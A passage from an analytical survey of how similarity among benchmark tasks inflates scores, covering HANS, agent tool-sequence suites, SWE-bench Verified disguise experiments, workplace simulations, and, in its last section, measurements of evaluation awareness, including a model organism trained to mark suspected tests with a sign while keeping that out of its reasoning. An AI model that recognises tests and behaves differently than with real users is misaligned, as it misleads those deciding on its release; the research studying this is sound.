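Four models trained on MNLI came close to that pattern, with nearly perfect scores where the rules worked and scores mostly below 10% where the rules failed. The strongest, Google's BERT, scored 84% on MNLI itself but answered incorrectly on every pair that swapped subject and object. Untrained people recruited online scored 75% on the entailment half and 77% on the non-entailment half, so the non-entailment half is not inherently harder.

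McCoy and colleagues then retrained the models with 30,000 extra pairs made from the HANS templates. Most did very well on HANS afterwards, but BERT's MNLI score only rose from 84.1% to 84.4%. The ordinary test barely distinguished a model with the shortcut from one without it, because so few pairs contradict the shortcut. The training set has 261, or 0.07% of the total. If the test set has a similar mix, a model that gets every such pair wrong loses less than a tenth of a point.

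Pairs with complete word overlap make up only about 0.6% of MNLI, so the strict rule cannot account for much of BERT's 84% accuracy. A looser tendency to answer "entailment" when the sentences look alike might account for more, but HANS does not measure it.

HANS is also homogeneous, with 30,000 pairs from 30 templates, so the retrained models might just have memorised the templates. McCoy and colleagues tested this by leaving some templates out of the retraining. BERT handled certain unseen templates, such as sentences that open with an adverb. But it scored 0% on passive sentences where the right answer was "entailment", probably because it had trained on many passive sentences labelled "non-entailment" and learned a new shortcut from them. The retraining did help on a separate set of sentences comparing animals, so the models had learned something beyond the templates.

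Later results depend heavily on the model. BERT still fails in the old way. *UNMASK* (2026) measured its accuracy at 9.5% on the word-overlap pairs that are not entailed. Training against shortcuts that the UNMASK method found automatically raised this to 54.3%, though results varied widely between runs. Newer models often do far better. *Whispers of Doubt Amidst Echoes of Triumph in NLP Robustness* (2023) reports 98.5% on the word-overlap part of HANS for DeBERTa-v3-Base, a successor to BERT. *When Does Meaning Backfire?* (Min, Yang and Wein, 2025) reports that GPT-4o scored 82% on HANS and 91% on MNLI, compared with 52% and 84% for the paper's own copy of BERT.

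An average score can hide a remaining weakness on one type of pair. In *Do LLMs Overcome Shortcut Learning?*, Yuan, Zhao and colleagues (2024) tested GPT-4 on the HANS pairs that are not entailed and found 100% accuracy for word overlap, 80% for grammatical units and 73.5% for unbroken stretches. Some smaller models had scores like BERT's. ChatGLM3-6B, given three worked examples, scored 100% when the answer was "entailment" and 0% when it was not. But it also scored only 35.6% on ordinary MNLI pairs, where guessing among three answers gives 33%, so it may have been giving the same answer to everything. A lopsided HANS score is therefore good evidence that a model uses a word-overlap rule only if the model can do the ordinary task.

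### Agents and their sequences of tools

Repetition among agent tasks is harder to spot because an agent's work does not reduce to one word or label. In *A Matter of TASTE*, Keren, Calderon and colleagues (2026) represent each task by the sequence of tools that a reference solution calls, ignoring the details passed to each tool. Cancelling one customer's flight therefore has the same sequence as cancelling another's, which is to look up the reservation and then cancel it. In a corrected version of τ²-Bench, the successor to the τ-bench suite of customer-service tasks, they found only 30 distinct sequences among the 50 airline tasks and 75 among the 114 retail tasks.

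Counting exact repeats misses near-duplicates, so Keren and colleagues also measure how much editing would turn one sequence into another. Adding or removing a tool counts as 1. Replacing a tool counts as 0.33 if the new one does a similar job (for example, a search for direct flights and a search for flights with one stop), 0.66 if both only read data or both change it, and 1 otherwise. A second measure is the share of distinct runs among all runs of two to six consecutive tools in the suite. A low share means that the same short routines recur often.

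TASTE, a method for generating new tasks, starts with sequences of tools and writes the stories afterwards. A simple statistical model proposes each next tool from the previous two, and learns from a language model's judgments of which sequences are plausible. The method groups 2,000 candidate sequences by similarity and picks a central one from each group. A language model then invents a customer, a request and database records to fit each chosen sequence. A task enters the suite only if an agent given partial hints can solve it. Finally, another model makes the tasks harder, for instance by having the customer withhold information or claim a false membership level, or by adding a fully booked flight on the right route as a decoy.

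The new suite is more varied by both measures, but the share of distinct runs is much better evidence of this than the edit distance. The average edit distance between airline tasks rose from 3.76 to 8.42. However, the average sequence also grew from 2.8 tools to 11.4, and longer sequences have more room to differ. Per tool, the distance fell. The share of distinct runs rose from 37% to 78%, and length cannot easily explain that, because longer sequences give routines more chances to recur.

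Scores mostly went down. Keren and colleagues paired six agents with one or two simulated customers, which gave 33 comparisons across airline, retail and telecom tasks. Success on a single attempt fell in 31 of them, stayed level in one and rose in one. With GPT-5.2 playing the customer, Gemini-3-Flash dropped from between 82% and 94% on the three original sets to between 55% and 61% on the new ones. (The paper's headline low of 28% counts a task only if the agent succeeds three times out of three.)

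The paper suggests that high scores on the old suite reflect saturation more than robust ability. The drop in scores on the new suite is weak evidence for that, because the new tasks are also longer and deliberately harder. In a separate comparison on airline and retail tasks, with Gemini-3-Flash simulating the customer, the hardening step alone cut two agents' success by 36% to 55%. With the same simulated customer, Gemini-3-Flash's total drop as an agent from the old suite to the new one was 53% on airline tasks and 50% on retail, so hardening could account for most of it.

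An extension to AppWorld, a suite in which agents write code to operate everyday apps, produced a similar result. Four agents solved 42% to 88% of a sample of the original tasks. They solved 84% to 86% of the newly generated tasks before those tasks were made harder, and 50% to 60% afterward. New tool sequences alone did not make the tasks harder, although the original sample had only 24 tasks.

Tool sequences also leave out part of what makes a task difficult. Two airline tasks may both end in a cancellation, but if one depends on a fare rule and the other on the customer's insurance, an agent must do more than repeat a routine to handle both correctly. The reference sequence is also only one possible solution, because agents can reach the same result through different tools.

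### Telling a skill from a shortcut

A shared pattern may be what a system needs to learn. Finegan-Dollak and colleagues say that the ordinary question split is the right test for a database assistant if the dataset covers everything users will want to ask. The assistant then only has to recognise the same requests in different words. But a system that has learned to list Professor Smith's courses and to list Friday courses should also be able to list the courses Smith teaches on Fridays, and the question split does not test that.

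*EHRSQL* (2023), a benchmark of questions about hospital records, repeats its patterns on purpose. Every question template appears in both the training and test data, in different wordings, and the test set contains more questions from the templates that a physician rated as important. If hospital staff mostly ask these questions, a system that has learned the templates has learned what the job requires. That depends on how well the templates cover real requests, which a high test score can't establish. Similarly, many τ-bench tasks share a routine that makes up much of a customer-service worker's day, so it is useful for an agent to learn.

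The most direct evidence comes from tasks on which the skill and the suspected shortcut lead to different answers. Half of HANS consists of such tasks. *Understanding Syllogistic Reasoning in LLMs from Formal and Natural Language Perspectives* (2025) applies a similar idea to newer models. A syllogism can be valid with an absurd conclusion or invalid with a sensible one, and a model that relies on plausibility will tend to reject the first and accept the second. The study scored 14 models against both logical validity and believability. Six of them matched validity more than 95% of the time, and Gemini 2.5 Flash reached 99.6% while matching believability at close to chance. Llama 3.2 3B scored 14.5 points higher on believability than on validity. On a suite where every valid conclusion was also believable, models that follow logic and models that follow plausibility could have earned similar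 scores.

Strong results on one such test don't transfer automatically to other abilities. *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures* (Song, Han and Goodman, 2026) reviews work on theory of mind, the ability to infer what other people believe, and reports that models such as GPT-4o and o1-mini could pass many standard tests but remained brittle under small changes to the stories. Researchers also test models this way in maths, by rewriting problems. GPT-4o and o1-mini are old now, and a model can be brittle for reasons other than relying on a shortcut, such as a change that makes the story confusing.

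The score of a deliberately limited system, like the template-filler, shows how much of the suite a shortcut could solve. The template-filler solved 80% of Advising and none of Academic. A similar score from another system doesn't prove that it uses the same shortcut. To find out, researchers need to look at what that system does, as Finegan-Dollak and colleagues did when they found a system giving old queries as answers to new questions.

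Comparable evidence for tool-using agents would require new tasks that match the old ones in length, difficulty and customer behaviour, and differ only in using tool sequences absent from the old suite. An agent that had learned the old suite's routines would do worse on the new tasks, while one that could plan from the policy and the available tools should do about equally well on both sets. The TASTE comparison changes all these features at once, so it cannot show which kind of agent it tested.

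## Tasks that share an environment

An agent that plans every task from scratch may still do better on a suite than it would elsewhere, because it already knows the environment the tasks share. People new to a job often lack this kind of knowledge, and may spend their first weeks learning where things are and what everyone calls them, even if they have all the necessary skills.

The most obvious advantage of knowing a project is recognizing its names. One task in SWE-bench Verified is to fix a bug in which Django overwrites a programmer's own version of the method get_FOO_display(). An agent that knows Django can guess from the name that the fault lies in the code for database models, and search there first. Knowing a project's file layout and coding conventions saves similar effort. Brand and Denain argue that training has probably exposed models to the architecture and style of these repositories,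 so the tasks may be easier than equally complex ones in private code, which is what most software engineers work on.

Agents also have to learn how their tools behave. *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?* (Xi, Guo and colleagues, 2026) describes ALFWorld, a household simulator that returns "Nothing happens" for every invalid command. An agent that already knows the valid commands has a large advantage over one that must discover them. Benchmark builders can also make a setting easier by leaving out whatever the task doesn't need, such as by giving an agent only the nine relevant files so that it doesn't have to find them among hundreds.

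These advantages carry over for anyone who plans to use an agent in the same environment, but they become a problem when the target population includes environments that the agent doesn't know or that nobody has tidied up.

### The composition of SWE-bench Verified

According to OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024), 93 software developers screened 1,699 tasks from the original SWE-bench. Three people labelled each task, and a serious objection from any of them excluded it. This removed 68.3% of the tasks. OpenAI then selected 500 of the remaining tasks, including as many as possible that would take over an hour and choosing the others at random. None of these rules balanced the number of tasks across the twelve repositories.

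*SWE-ABS* (2026), a project that strengthens the suite's tests, lists how many tasks come from each one:

| Repository | Purpose | Tasks | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Django | web framework | 231 | 46.2% |
| SymPy | symbolic mathematics | 75 | 15.0% |
| Sphinx | documentation | 44 | 8.8% |
| Matplotlib | plotting | 34 | 6.8% |
| scikit-learn | machine learning | 32 | 6.4% |
| Astropy | astronomy | 22 | 4.4% |
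| xarray | labelled data arrays | 22 | 4.4% |
| pytest | software testing | 19 | 3.8% |
| Pylint | code checking | 10 | 2.0% |
| Requests | web requests | 8 | 1.6% |
| seaborn | statistical plots | 2 | 0.4% |
| Flask | web framework | 1 | 0.2% |

If a system improves by 10 points only on Django, its overall score rises by 4.6 points. The same improvement on each of the five smallest repositories raises the overall score by 0.8 points.

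The imbalance also makes the suite a less precise guide to performance on other repositories. The average repository has 42 tasks, but most tasks come from much larger ones, and the average task belongs to a repository with 129. The design effect depends on this larger number. If, for illustration, results within a repository had a correlation (ρ) of 0.05, the design effect would be 1 + 128 × 0.05, or about 7.4, and the 500 tasks would give about as much precision as 67 independent ones. If a system always solved either all or none of a repository's tasks, the suite would give about as much precision as four independent tasks.

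Tasks from one repository also share grading software. An agent passes a task if its change fixes the tests that the bug had broken and leaves the other tests working. Each repository has a short script that reads the test log to see which tests passed. *UTBoost* (Yu, Zhu et al., 2025) found that these scripts often misread the logs. The Django script, for example, mishandled entries that ran over two lines and recorded the comment "Regression for #9362" as the name of a test. Such defects had caused errors in the lists of required tests for 271 of the suite's 500 tasks. After correcting the scripts, Yu and colleagues found 79 faulty patches from various agents that the suite had counted as correct. Errors in a few lines of code had affected more than half the suite, which would be much less likely if every task had its own environment.

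### Disguising a familiar repository

Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Schrödinger's Code Repository*, tested how much agents depend on the familiar appearance of these repositories. Their method, SchrodingerRepo, disguises the code in four ways while trying to keep the task the same:

1. **Problem text.** One language model rewrites the bug report, and another checks that the new version keeps every requirement.
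2. **Names.** The method replaces the repository's own names for files, folders, classes and functions. Django's QuerySet might become LedgerSuite, and "Query" then becomes "Ledger" in other names as well. The real files keep their old names, and a translator converts whatever the agent reads and then converts its commands back.
3. **Order of code.** The method shuffles functions, classes and methods within a file, while keeping any order that the program needs in order to run.
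4. **Equivalent rewriting.** A language model rewrites the code around the bug so that it looks different but behaves the same, bug included.

For reordering and rewriting, Chen and colleagues ran the project's tests and kept a disguised repository only if the tests that had passed before still passed and the tests for the bug still failed. An engineer did a final review of each rewritten bug report. For all four types of change, people compared 100 random tasks with the originals and confirmed that the bug and the necessary information were the same. After a run, the method converts the agent's changes back and grades them in the original repository.

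Four models attempted the tasks with the same simple scaffold, which allowed up to 250 actions per task. Each disguised result is an average over three disguises.

| Model | Original | New problem text | New names | New order | Rewritten code | All four | Extra actions with all four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.1 | 44.6% | 44.6% | 37.2% | 43.0% | 43.4% | 36.2% | 62% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 46.8% | 46.8% | 40.4% | 43.4% | 44.6% | 35.6% | 76% |
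| DeepSeek-v4-Flash | 72.8% | 70.8% | 66.8% | 72.0% | 70.0% | 66.8% | 116% |
| Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite | 56.7% | – | – | – | – | 42.3% | 81% |

With the full disguise, solve rates fell by 6.0 to 11.2 points for the models that attempted all 500 tasks. Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite's rate fell by 14.4 points, but it attempted only the 300 tasks with the strongest signs of contamination. To find these signs, human experts had shown each model the bug report piece by piece, without the code, and noted when it produced details they had not yet revealed. Every model produced such details on more than 65% of tasks, and recalled part of the actual fix or its tests on more than 18%.

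Renaming caused most of the drop, and for DeepSeek-v4-Flash it caused all of it. The comparison between types of change is uneven, though. Renaming covered the entire repository, but to save computation, Chen and colleagues reordered only the files that the official fix had touched and rewrote only the code near the fix. Broader reordering and rewriting might have caused a larger drop.

For the two models with a published breakdown, 82% to 84% of the additional actions were spent moving around the repository, searching, reading and running small experiments. On the get_FOO_display() bug, the agent in the original repository searched for the method's name in the database code and found the right file immediately. In the disguised repository, it listed folders, searched source and test files, and read configuration files before it identified the fault. It reached the same fix in 217 actions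 instead of 37.

This pattern does not yet show that familiarity had helped, because the disguise might make the code harder for any agent, even one that had never seen Django. A programmer can infer something about what a piece of code does from the name "Query", whereas "Ledger" is misleading. The translator could also have introduced mistakes. Chen and colleagues therefore tried the full disguise on 110 tasks from SWE-rebench, a suite of recent bugs, all created after the release of GPT-5.4-mini. The model solved 19 tasks (17.27%) with the disguise and 19 without it. With the disguise, it took 8% more actions and read 22% more text, compared with increases of 76% and 255% on SWE-bench Verified. If misleading names or a faulty translator were enough to explain the earlier losses, the model should have solved fewer of the SWE-rebench tasks with the disguise too.

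Nineteen solved tasks is a small sample, however. On SWE-bench Verified, GPT-5.4-mini solved about 24% fewer tasks with the disguise. The same proportional drop here would be four or five tasks, which chance could plausibly hide. The recent tasks were also much harder for the model, and the few it solved may have had faults so obvious that names hardly mattered. The comparison included no other model.

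Even a larger version would not show whether the models had memorised particular fixes or had learned a repository such as Django more generally. Either would make the tasks harder for them under new names. Memorised fixes are contamination and are useless for new bugs, while knowledge of Django would help with next year's Django bugs but not with a company's private code. The recent tasks cannot separate the two, because they differ from SWE-bench Verified in their repositories as well as their age. A better test would use new bugs from the same twelve repositories, with and without the disguise. If the disguise still lowered the solve rate, memory of old fixes could not be the reason. Chen and colleagues report that effort on the recent tasks rose more in old and widely used repositories, which suggests knowledge of the repository, but they give no solve rates for these groups.

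They also tried the disguise on 144 questions about how three other repositories work, where there is no bug to fix. GPT-5.4-mini's average score fell from 70.4 to 65.7, while DeepSeek-v4-Flash's fell only from 73.0 to 72.4. Renaming again had the largest effect. They had no newer questions for comparison, so the drop may partly reflect names that are less informative to any reader.

### A company built before its tasks

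An agent can also benefit from a setting it has never seen, if the builder has tidied it. In *WorkWorlds*, Hua and Lian (2026) measured this effect in a simulated pharmaceutical company. They built the company from a real one's records, which they rewrote so that nothing matched a real product, filing or person. The agents are therefore unlikely to have remembered anything useful about it.

Most workplace benchmarks begin with a task and then collect the files for it, but Hua and Lian built the company first. Each run fixes a version of the company's records, a date and an employee's position, which determine the files the agent can see. The agent then receives a task. Two experts with over ten years in the industry wrote eight tasks, such as auditing a change of supplier, based on real events and with 72 scoring criteria in total. Each expert also chose a small set of files for every task,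 as the builder of an ordinary benchmark would. These sets had a median of nine files, while some employees could see 775.

Claude Opus 5, Grok 4.6 and GPT-5.6 Sol attempted each of the eight tasks four times with access to everything the employee could see, and twice with each expert's selection. The tasks, scoring rules and agent settings stayed the same across all 192 runs. The agents met 68.0% of the criteria with full access and 76.7% with the experts' selections. The first expert's selections raised that share by 9.1 points (95% interval 2.3 to 14.7) and the second's by 8.2 points (−1.2 to 16.7). The intervals are wide because there were only eight tasks.

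The difference seems to come almost entirely from search. Hua and Lian checked whether agents had opened the files that each criterion depended on. Agents had done so for 72.8% of criteria in the full company and 90.4% in the small environments, even though they read nearly twice as many files per run in the full company (28.6 against 15.2). When agents found the evidence, they passed 84.2% of the time in the full company and 82.7% in the small environments, so the hundreds of irrelevant files apparently did little harm once an agent had found the right ones. This last comparison is weaker than the others, because the criteria for which agents found the evidence in the full company may have been easier.

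Small environments usually make tasks easier, but one task, defending a validation decision, was harder in them. Agents found the evidence equally often in both settings (78.5%), yet their pass rate was 13 points lower in the small environments, and both experts' selections lowered it. Hua and Lian suggest that the experts left out related records that the agents needed to interpret the evidence. On another task, the second expert's first selection lacked a document that all 14 criteria required, which would have made the task impossible, but reviewers caught this before the runs.

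One more apparent exception seems to be due to chance. On a task to assess a product's shelf life, agents scored 3.3 points lower in the first expert's environment than in the full company. The second expert had picked exactly the same files, but agents scored 10 points higher there than in the full company. Scores in two identical environments therefore differed by 13.3 points, the largest difference for any task. This casts doubt on another of the study's findings, an average gap of 6.6 points between the two experts' environments for the same task. The average ignores the direction of each difference, so random variation between runs increases it.

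Trimming also narrowed Claude Opus 5's lead over Grok 4.6, from 14.2 points in the full company to 7.7 in the small environments, but the overall order of the three agents stayed the same. Hua and Lian believe the lead was larger in the full company because Claude Opus 5 is better at finding evidence. If so, a suite that gives every agent the right files would fail to measure much of that advantage.

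For the employees with the largest collections, the experts selected about 1% of the available files, and the study did not test less drastic trimming. It also covers only one company, so nobody yet knows how large the effect would be at a company with fewer or better-organised documents.

### Training in one environment or many

Training experiments show more directly how much of an agent's skill is specific to one environment. Xi and colleagues used reinforcement learning, in which an agent attempts tasks and training strengthens the behaviour that led to success. They trained two small language models, with 3 billion and 7 billion parameters, in one of five text environments: a shopping site, a search engine for answering questions, a crafting game, the ALFWorld household, and BabyAI, a simulated grid of rooms and objects.

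Training carried over very well to harder tasks in the same environment, but much less to other environments. Training the larger model on only the easier shopping tasks raised its success rate on the harder ones from 17.4% to 77.5%. Averaged over the five choices of training environment, the smaller model gained about 51 points in the environment where it trained and 3.3 points in the others, while the larger model gained about 41 and 3.4. A test on new tasks from the same shopping site would therefore have shown a large improvement, most of which would not have appeared in other environments.

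Results varied widely around these averages. After training with the search engine, the larger model's score on the shopping site rose from 28.6 to 47.1, apparently because it had learned to write shorter, more specific searches. After training in BabyAI, its score on the shopping site fell to 10.3. BabyAI lists the valid actions at every step, and Xi and colleagues think the agent had come to depend on the list. *Paying Less Generalization Tax* (2026) also found that training agents in one domain improved their results there but often lowered them in others.

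Sharing an environment doesn't guarantee transfer either, if the kind of work changes. *Don't Claim Benchmark-Oriented Optimization Improves General Coding Capability* (Shibaev, Kudrevskaia et al., 2026) tested seven public models on three new sets of tasks using Django's code. The models had to write a method from its description, finish a half-written method, or find and repair a broken one. Other developers had trained these models on records of agents fixing software issues, which raised their scores on SWE-bench Verified by 13 to 33 points. On the Django tasks, however, 13 of the 21 results got worse after this training. Six of the seven models did improve at writing methods from descriptions, but by at most 4.7 points.

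Shibaev and colleagues then trained two models directly on each type of Django task. The models improved by 5 to 23 points on the type they had practised, but 8 of the 12 results on the other two types fell. Some of these results fell because the models failed to give answers in the required form. The models may also have known Django so well before this training that it could teach them little more about it. Because the models worked without an agent's usual tools, the tests may also have missed improvements in searching a repository. Still, the results suggest that the public models had mostly learned to fix issues rather than to work on Django in general.

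For transfer, the choice of training environments matters at least as much as their number. When Xi and colleagues trained the larger model in the crafting game, its shopping score rose to 38.3, but when they then added BabyAI, the score dropped to 23.0. Training on all five environments together gave good results in all five, but left no unseen environment for testing transfer.

In *Beyond Simply Environment Scaling*, Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2026) used 200 environments in which agents act on what they see in images. When they increased the number of training environments but kept the total amount of computing fixed, performance fluctuated and sometimes fell. They then compared all 200 environments with two sets of 30. One set was a random sample spread evenly over human-assigned categories. For the other, a language model broke recordings of agents' attempts into small abilities, such as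 identifying a target's position. A selection procedure then added environments one at a time, favouring those that needed new abilities and avoiding those that resembled earlier choices or whose training changed the model in a conflicting direction.

The table gives results in environments outside the training set, as success rates for one-step tasks and standardised scores for longer tasks.

| Training environments | 4B model, one step | 4B model, many steps | 8B model, one step | 8B model, many steps |
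|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13.8 | 9.5 | 16.3 | 11.2 |
| All 200 | 17.6 | 8.3 | 19.6 | 12.5 |
| 30 random | 17.9 | 7.1 | 20.8 | 9.5 |
| 30 selected | 21.0 | 12.2 | 23.2 | 17.0 |

The 30 selected environments gave better results than all 200 on every measure. Thirty random ones gave about the same results as all 200 on the one-step tasks and somewhat worse results on the longer ones. When Zhu and colleagues removed the penalty for similar environments, the procedure chose 41 instead of 30, and the smaller model's results fell to 18.6 and 11.0. Without the penalty for conflicting environments, it chose 34, and the results fell to 18.5 and 6.8. Conflicting environments therefore seem to have done more harm than similar ones, at least on the longer tasks.

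These results are weaker evidence against large collections than they look, because the total amount of computation was fixed. With 200 environments, an agent gets much less practice in each, and Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that it may not have finished learning some of them. More computation might favour the full collection. The problem may also be worse for agents that work from images. In a separate comparison, training on a mixture of environments instead of one at a time lowered performance by 10.7% when the agents saw images, but by 1.3% when they received the same information as text.

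## Shared test format in measurements of evaluation awareness

Similarity among tasks can distort measurements not only of skill but also of *evaluation awareness*, a model's ability to tell a test from ordinary use. A model that recognises a safety test may behave differently in it than it would with real users, and the result could mislead anyone deciding whether to release the model.

To measure evaluation awareness, researchers need examples of tests and of ordinary use. The tests usually come from public benchmarks, which contain many multiple-choice questions and short problems in a fixed layout, while the ordinary use comes from people's conversations with chatbots. Any system that can detect a list of answer options can therefore separate many of the tests from the conversations, whether or not it has any concept of being tested.

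### Questions, written reasoning and probes

The simplest method is to show a model the transcript of an interaction and ask whether it came from a test. Needham, Edkins and colleagues built the first dedicated benchmark for this in 2025. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) reports that the earlier benchmark contained 1,000 transcripts from 61 sources, and that nine leading models scored AUROCs of up to 0.83 overall and 0.95 on transcripts of agents at work.

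AUROC is the chance that a detector scores a randomly chosen test transcript higher than a randomly chosen transcript of ordinary use, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. It is useful here because the question mentions evaluation, which may make a model more inclined to answer "test". If this raises every score equally, the transcripts keep the same order and the AUROC doesn't change. But if it mostly raises the scores of ambiguous transcripts, the AUROC will change.

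Developers more often have a second language model search the tested model's written reasoning for remarks about being tested. This misses any recognition that the model doesn't write down. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (Donnelly, Chapple et al., 2026) cites a comparison of two Anthropic models by the UK AI Security Institute. When the institute asked after the interaction, Claude Opus 4.6 had a detection rate of 45.5%, compared with 12.5% for Opus 4.5. But Opus 4.6 mentioned being tested unprompted only 2.3% of the time, compared with 11.0% for Opus 4.5, so someone who read only the reasoning would have concluded that awareness had fallen.

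A *probe* avoids asking the model anything. It is a simple classifier that works on a model's activations, the numbers that the model computes as it reads a text. Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models*, built probes for Llama-3.3-70B in four steps:

1. Record the activations at one layer of the model for pairs of prompts, where one of each pair points to a test and the other to ordinary use.
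2. Subtract the average activation for ordinary use from the average for tests. The result is a direction in the space of activations.
3. For a new prompt, measure how far the activations lie along that direction, and average over all the words.
4. Classify the prompt as a test if the average passes a threshold.

The probe that Nguyen and colleagues chose reached an AUROC of 0.816 on a set of questions about whether a text came from testing or deployment. A classifier that used only prompt length scored 0.584, one that counted special characters scored 0.598, and a random direction scored 0.517. These comparisons rule out a few crude cues as explanations for the probe's score, but not layout in general. They also noticed that the prompts the probe classified as tests often had more structure or formatting, and that the probe reacted to ordinary users' maths questions when these resembled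 benchmark problems.

A short calculation shows how far layout alone could carry a detector. Let *a* be the share of the tests that have a benchmark layout and *b* the share of the ordinary prompts that do. A detector that responds only to this layout ranks a pair correctly if the test has it and the ordinary prompt doesn't, and wrongly in the reverse case. All other pairs are ties, which count as half. Its AUROC is therefore

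0.5 + (*a* − *b*)/2.

A detector that relies only on the layout of tests scores a perfect 1 if every test has that layout and no ordinary prompt does, and 0.5 if the layout is equally common in both sets. Adding more benchmarks exposes such a detector only if the new ones look different, so using many sources doesn't guarantee a good measurement.

### Crossing format with context

Devbunova (2026), in *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, tested this directly by varying format and context separately. Format was either a benchmark layout or free text, and context was either a test or a real user's request. That gives four groups of prompts:

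- **Test items in benchmark format** came from three well-known suites, MMLU, ARC and GSM8K.
- **Ordinary requests in free text** were the first messages in conversations from ShareGPT, a collection of real chatbot use.
- **Conversational test items** were the opening lines of dialogues in MuTual, a test of reasoning about conversation.
- **Ordinary requests in benchmark format** were ShareGPT messages that another model, DeepSeek-V3, had rewritten as multiple-choice questions or structured problems.

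Researchers usually train a probe on only the first two groups. Devbunova did this with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, using 1,076 prompts of matched length from each group, and then applied the probe to the other two. Devbunova also trained a second probe on all four groups. The table shows the share of prompts that each probe classified as tests.

| Group | Correct answer | Standard probe | Probe trained on all four groups |
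|---|---|---|---|
| Test items, benchmark format | test | 98.8% | 98.5% |
| Test items, conversational | test | 0.0% | 100.0% |
| Ordinary requests, free text | ordinary use | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Ordinary requests, benchmark format | ordinary use | 94.5% | 7.2% |

The standard probe's classifications followed format almost perfectly and context hardly at all. When Devbunova had the ordinary requests rewritten in formal academic prose without a benchmark layout, the probe classified almost none of them as tests, so it was responding to layout rather than formal tone. Some of the multiple-choice rewrites had accidentally included answers, and removing those answers raised the share classified as tests from 55–70% to about 94%.

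The "correct" answers in two of the groups are debatable, though. A question with four lettered options is good evidence of a test no matter who first asked it, so a sensible reader might well call it one. Similarly, the opening line of a dialogue contains little to show that it belongs to a benchmark. The standard probe's errors show which cue it uses, not that Llama is bad at judging when it is being tested.

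This also inflates the second probe's results. It identified all the conversational test items, even though their text contains almost nothing about testing. More likely, it learned to recognise the sources. Devbunova trained it on 80% of the pooled prompts and tested it on the other 20%, so every source appeared in both parts, just as the same queries appeared in both parts of the text-to-SQL question split. All the ordinary requests came from ShareGPT, and DeepSeek-V3 did all the rewriting. A probe could classify nearly every prompt correctly by learning the look of a MuTual dialogue and the style of DeepSeek-V3's rewrites, without representing context at all.

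Devbunova's results on safety tests support the same conclusion. Neither probe classified any of 920 prompts from AdvBench and HarmBench as tests. If the second probe had learned what tests have in common, it would probably have flagged at least a few. However, Llama-3.1-8B may not recognise these prompts as tests, in which case no probe could find that recognition in its activations.

### Open models on the crossed data

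Probes might follow format even if the models would use better evidence when asked. Nayan, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*, checked this with 37 open models from seven families. They first asked the models to classify 500 chat transcripts from the Needham benchmark. Twenty-four did better than chance. The best, Qwen3-14B, reached an AUROC of 0.714, compared with 0.819 for human annotators.

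Within a model family, versions trained to follow instructions scored 0.05 to 0.17 higher than versions without that training, while a tenfold increase in size added only about 0.07. Letting a model reason before answering made no reliable difference.

Nayan and colleagues then put Devbunova's crossed data, 5,733 prompts in all, to the models and obtained 32 valid runs. Scores fell sharply for models that had done well on the chat transcripts:

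| Model | AUROC, chat transcripts | AUROC, crossed data |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B-Instruct | 0.676 | 0.508 |
| Qwen3-8B, without reasoning | 0.675 | 0.459 |
| Qwen3-4B, without reasoning | 0.667 | 0.541 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0.644 | 0.491 |

The Gemma and Llama models in the table called nearly everything in benchmark format a test, so they were right on over 90% of the test items in that format but almost none of the ordinary requests. Gemma-3-1B-Instruct, one of the smallest models, had the best score on the crossed data, 0.622. Models of that size had been close to chance on the chat transcripts, so this score may reflect some other surface difference between the groups.

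The drop from 0.676 to 0.508 probably overstates how much of the first score was due to format. The chat transcripts contain whole conversations, while the crossed data contain single prompts, which offer less evidence of any kind. The crossed data also inherit the debatable labels. They are convincing evidence that these models rely on layout when they have few other clues, but weaker evidence about how the models would treat a realistic test with other clues, such as a fictional company whose emails are all implausibly relevant.

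### Signals inside the model

A model may represent the difference between tests and ordinary use even if its answers don't reveal it. Nayan and colleagues looked for such a representation by altering the questions Nguyen and colleagues had used. Even neutral paraphrases significantly lowered the accuracy of 13 of 36 models. Other versions kept the question and added text, such as a demand for a particular reply format, a statement that the assistant was being tested, or a further warning that training would modify a model that failed to comply.

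Adding the warning lowered Gemma-2-9B-Instruct's accuracy from 57.5% to 33.8%. Yet a probe trained on its activations for the original questions kept an AUROC of at least 0.98 on every version with added text. Nayan and colleagues conclude that the changes destroyed the model's answers but left its internal representation intact.

This result is less impressive than it sounds because the added text was the same for tests and ordinary use and left the original wording in place, so the probe could still use any difference in layout or phrasing that it had learned. Gemma's accuracy collapsed because it answered "test" more often after reading that it was being tested, which is a reasonable response. Its accuracy rose by 5 points on the test items and fell by 52.5 points on the rest.

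As a harder check of the internal signal, Nayan and colleagues trained probes for ten Gemma models on separate pairs of prompts and applied them to the crossed data. At each model's best layer, the AUROC was between 0.63 and 0.75, well below 0.98 but above chance. These scores overstate the probes' performance, because they chose the best layer by its score on the same data. Averaged over all layers, the probes scored between 0.46 and 0.60. There may be some signal that format doesn't explain, but it is much weaker than the first experiment suggests.

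Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, found a similar gap between probe scores and what models write. Their probes for six open models separated benchmark questions from real conversations with an AUROC above 0.7 at the best layer. But a prompt's probe score hardly predicted whether the model would mention being tested when it answered. The correlation never exceeded 0.19, and for four of the six models it was no better than a random direction's.

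Models may often recognise tests without saying so, or the probes may be detecting something about the datasets. The figures are not enough to tell which. The models also mentioned being tested so rarely that there was little variation for any probe to predict. At least 93.9% of each model's answers received the lowest score for awareness.

To judge a probe, researchers need to know whether the model recognised each prompt as an evaluation. Donnelly and colleagues tried to record this by fine-tuning Qwen3.5-27B on about 164,000 invented documents describing a family of models that add a section sign, §, to their answers whenever they believe they are being evaluated. Further training discouraged the model from discussing evaluation or the sign in its reasoning. The sign then served as a label for recognition that the model didn't put into words.

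The model's use of the sign depended heavily on format. When the instructions identified it as one of the invented models but didn't say whether the prompt was a test, it used the sign at these rates:

| Prompts | Kind | Answers with the sign |
|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | questions with a set answer format | 99.9% |
| MMLU | multiple-choice exam | 99.7% |
| WildChat | real conversations | 14.8% |
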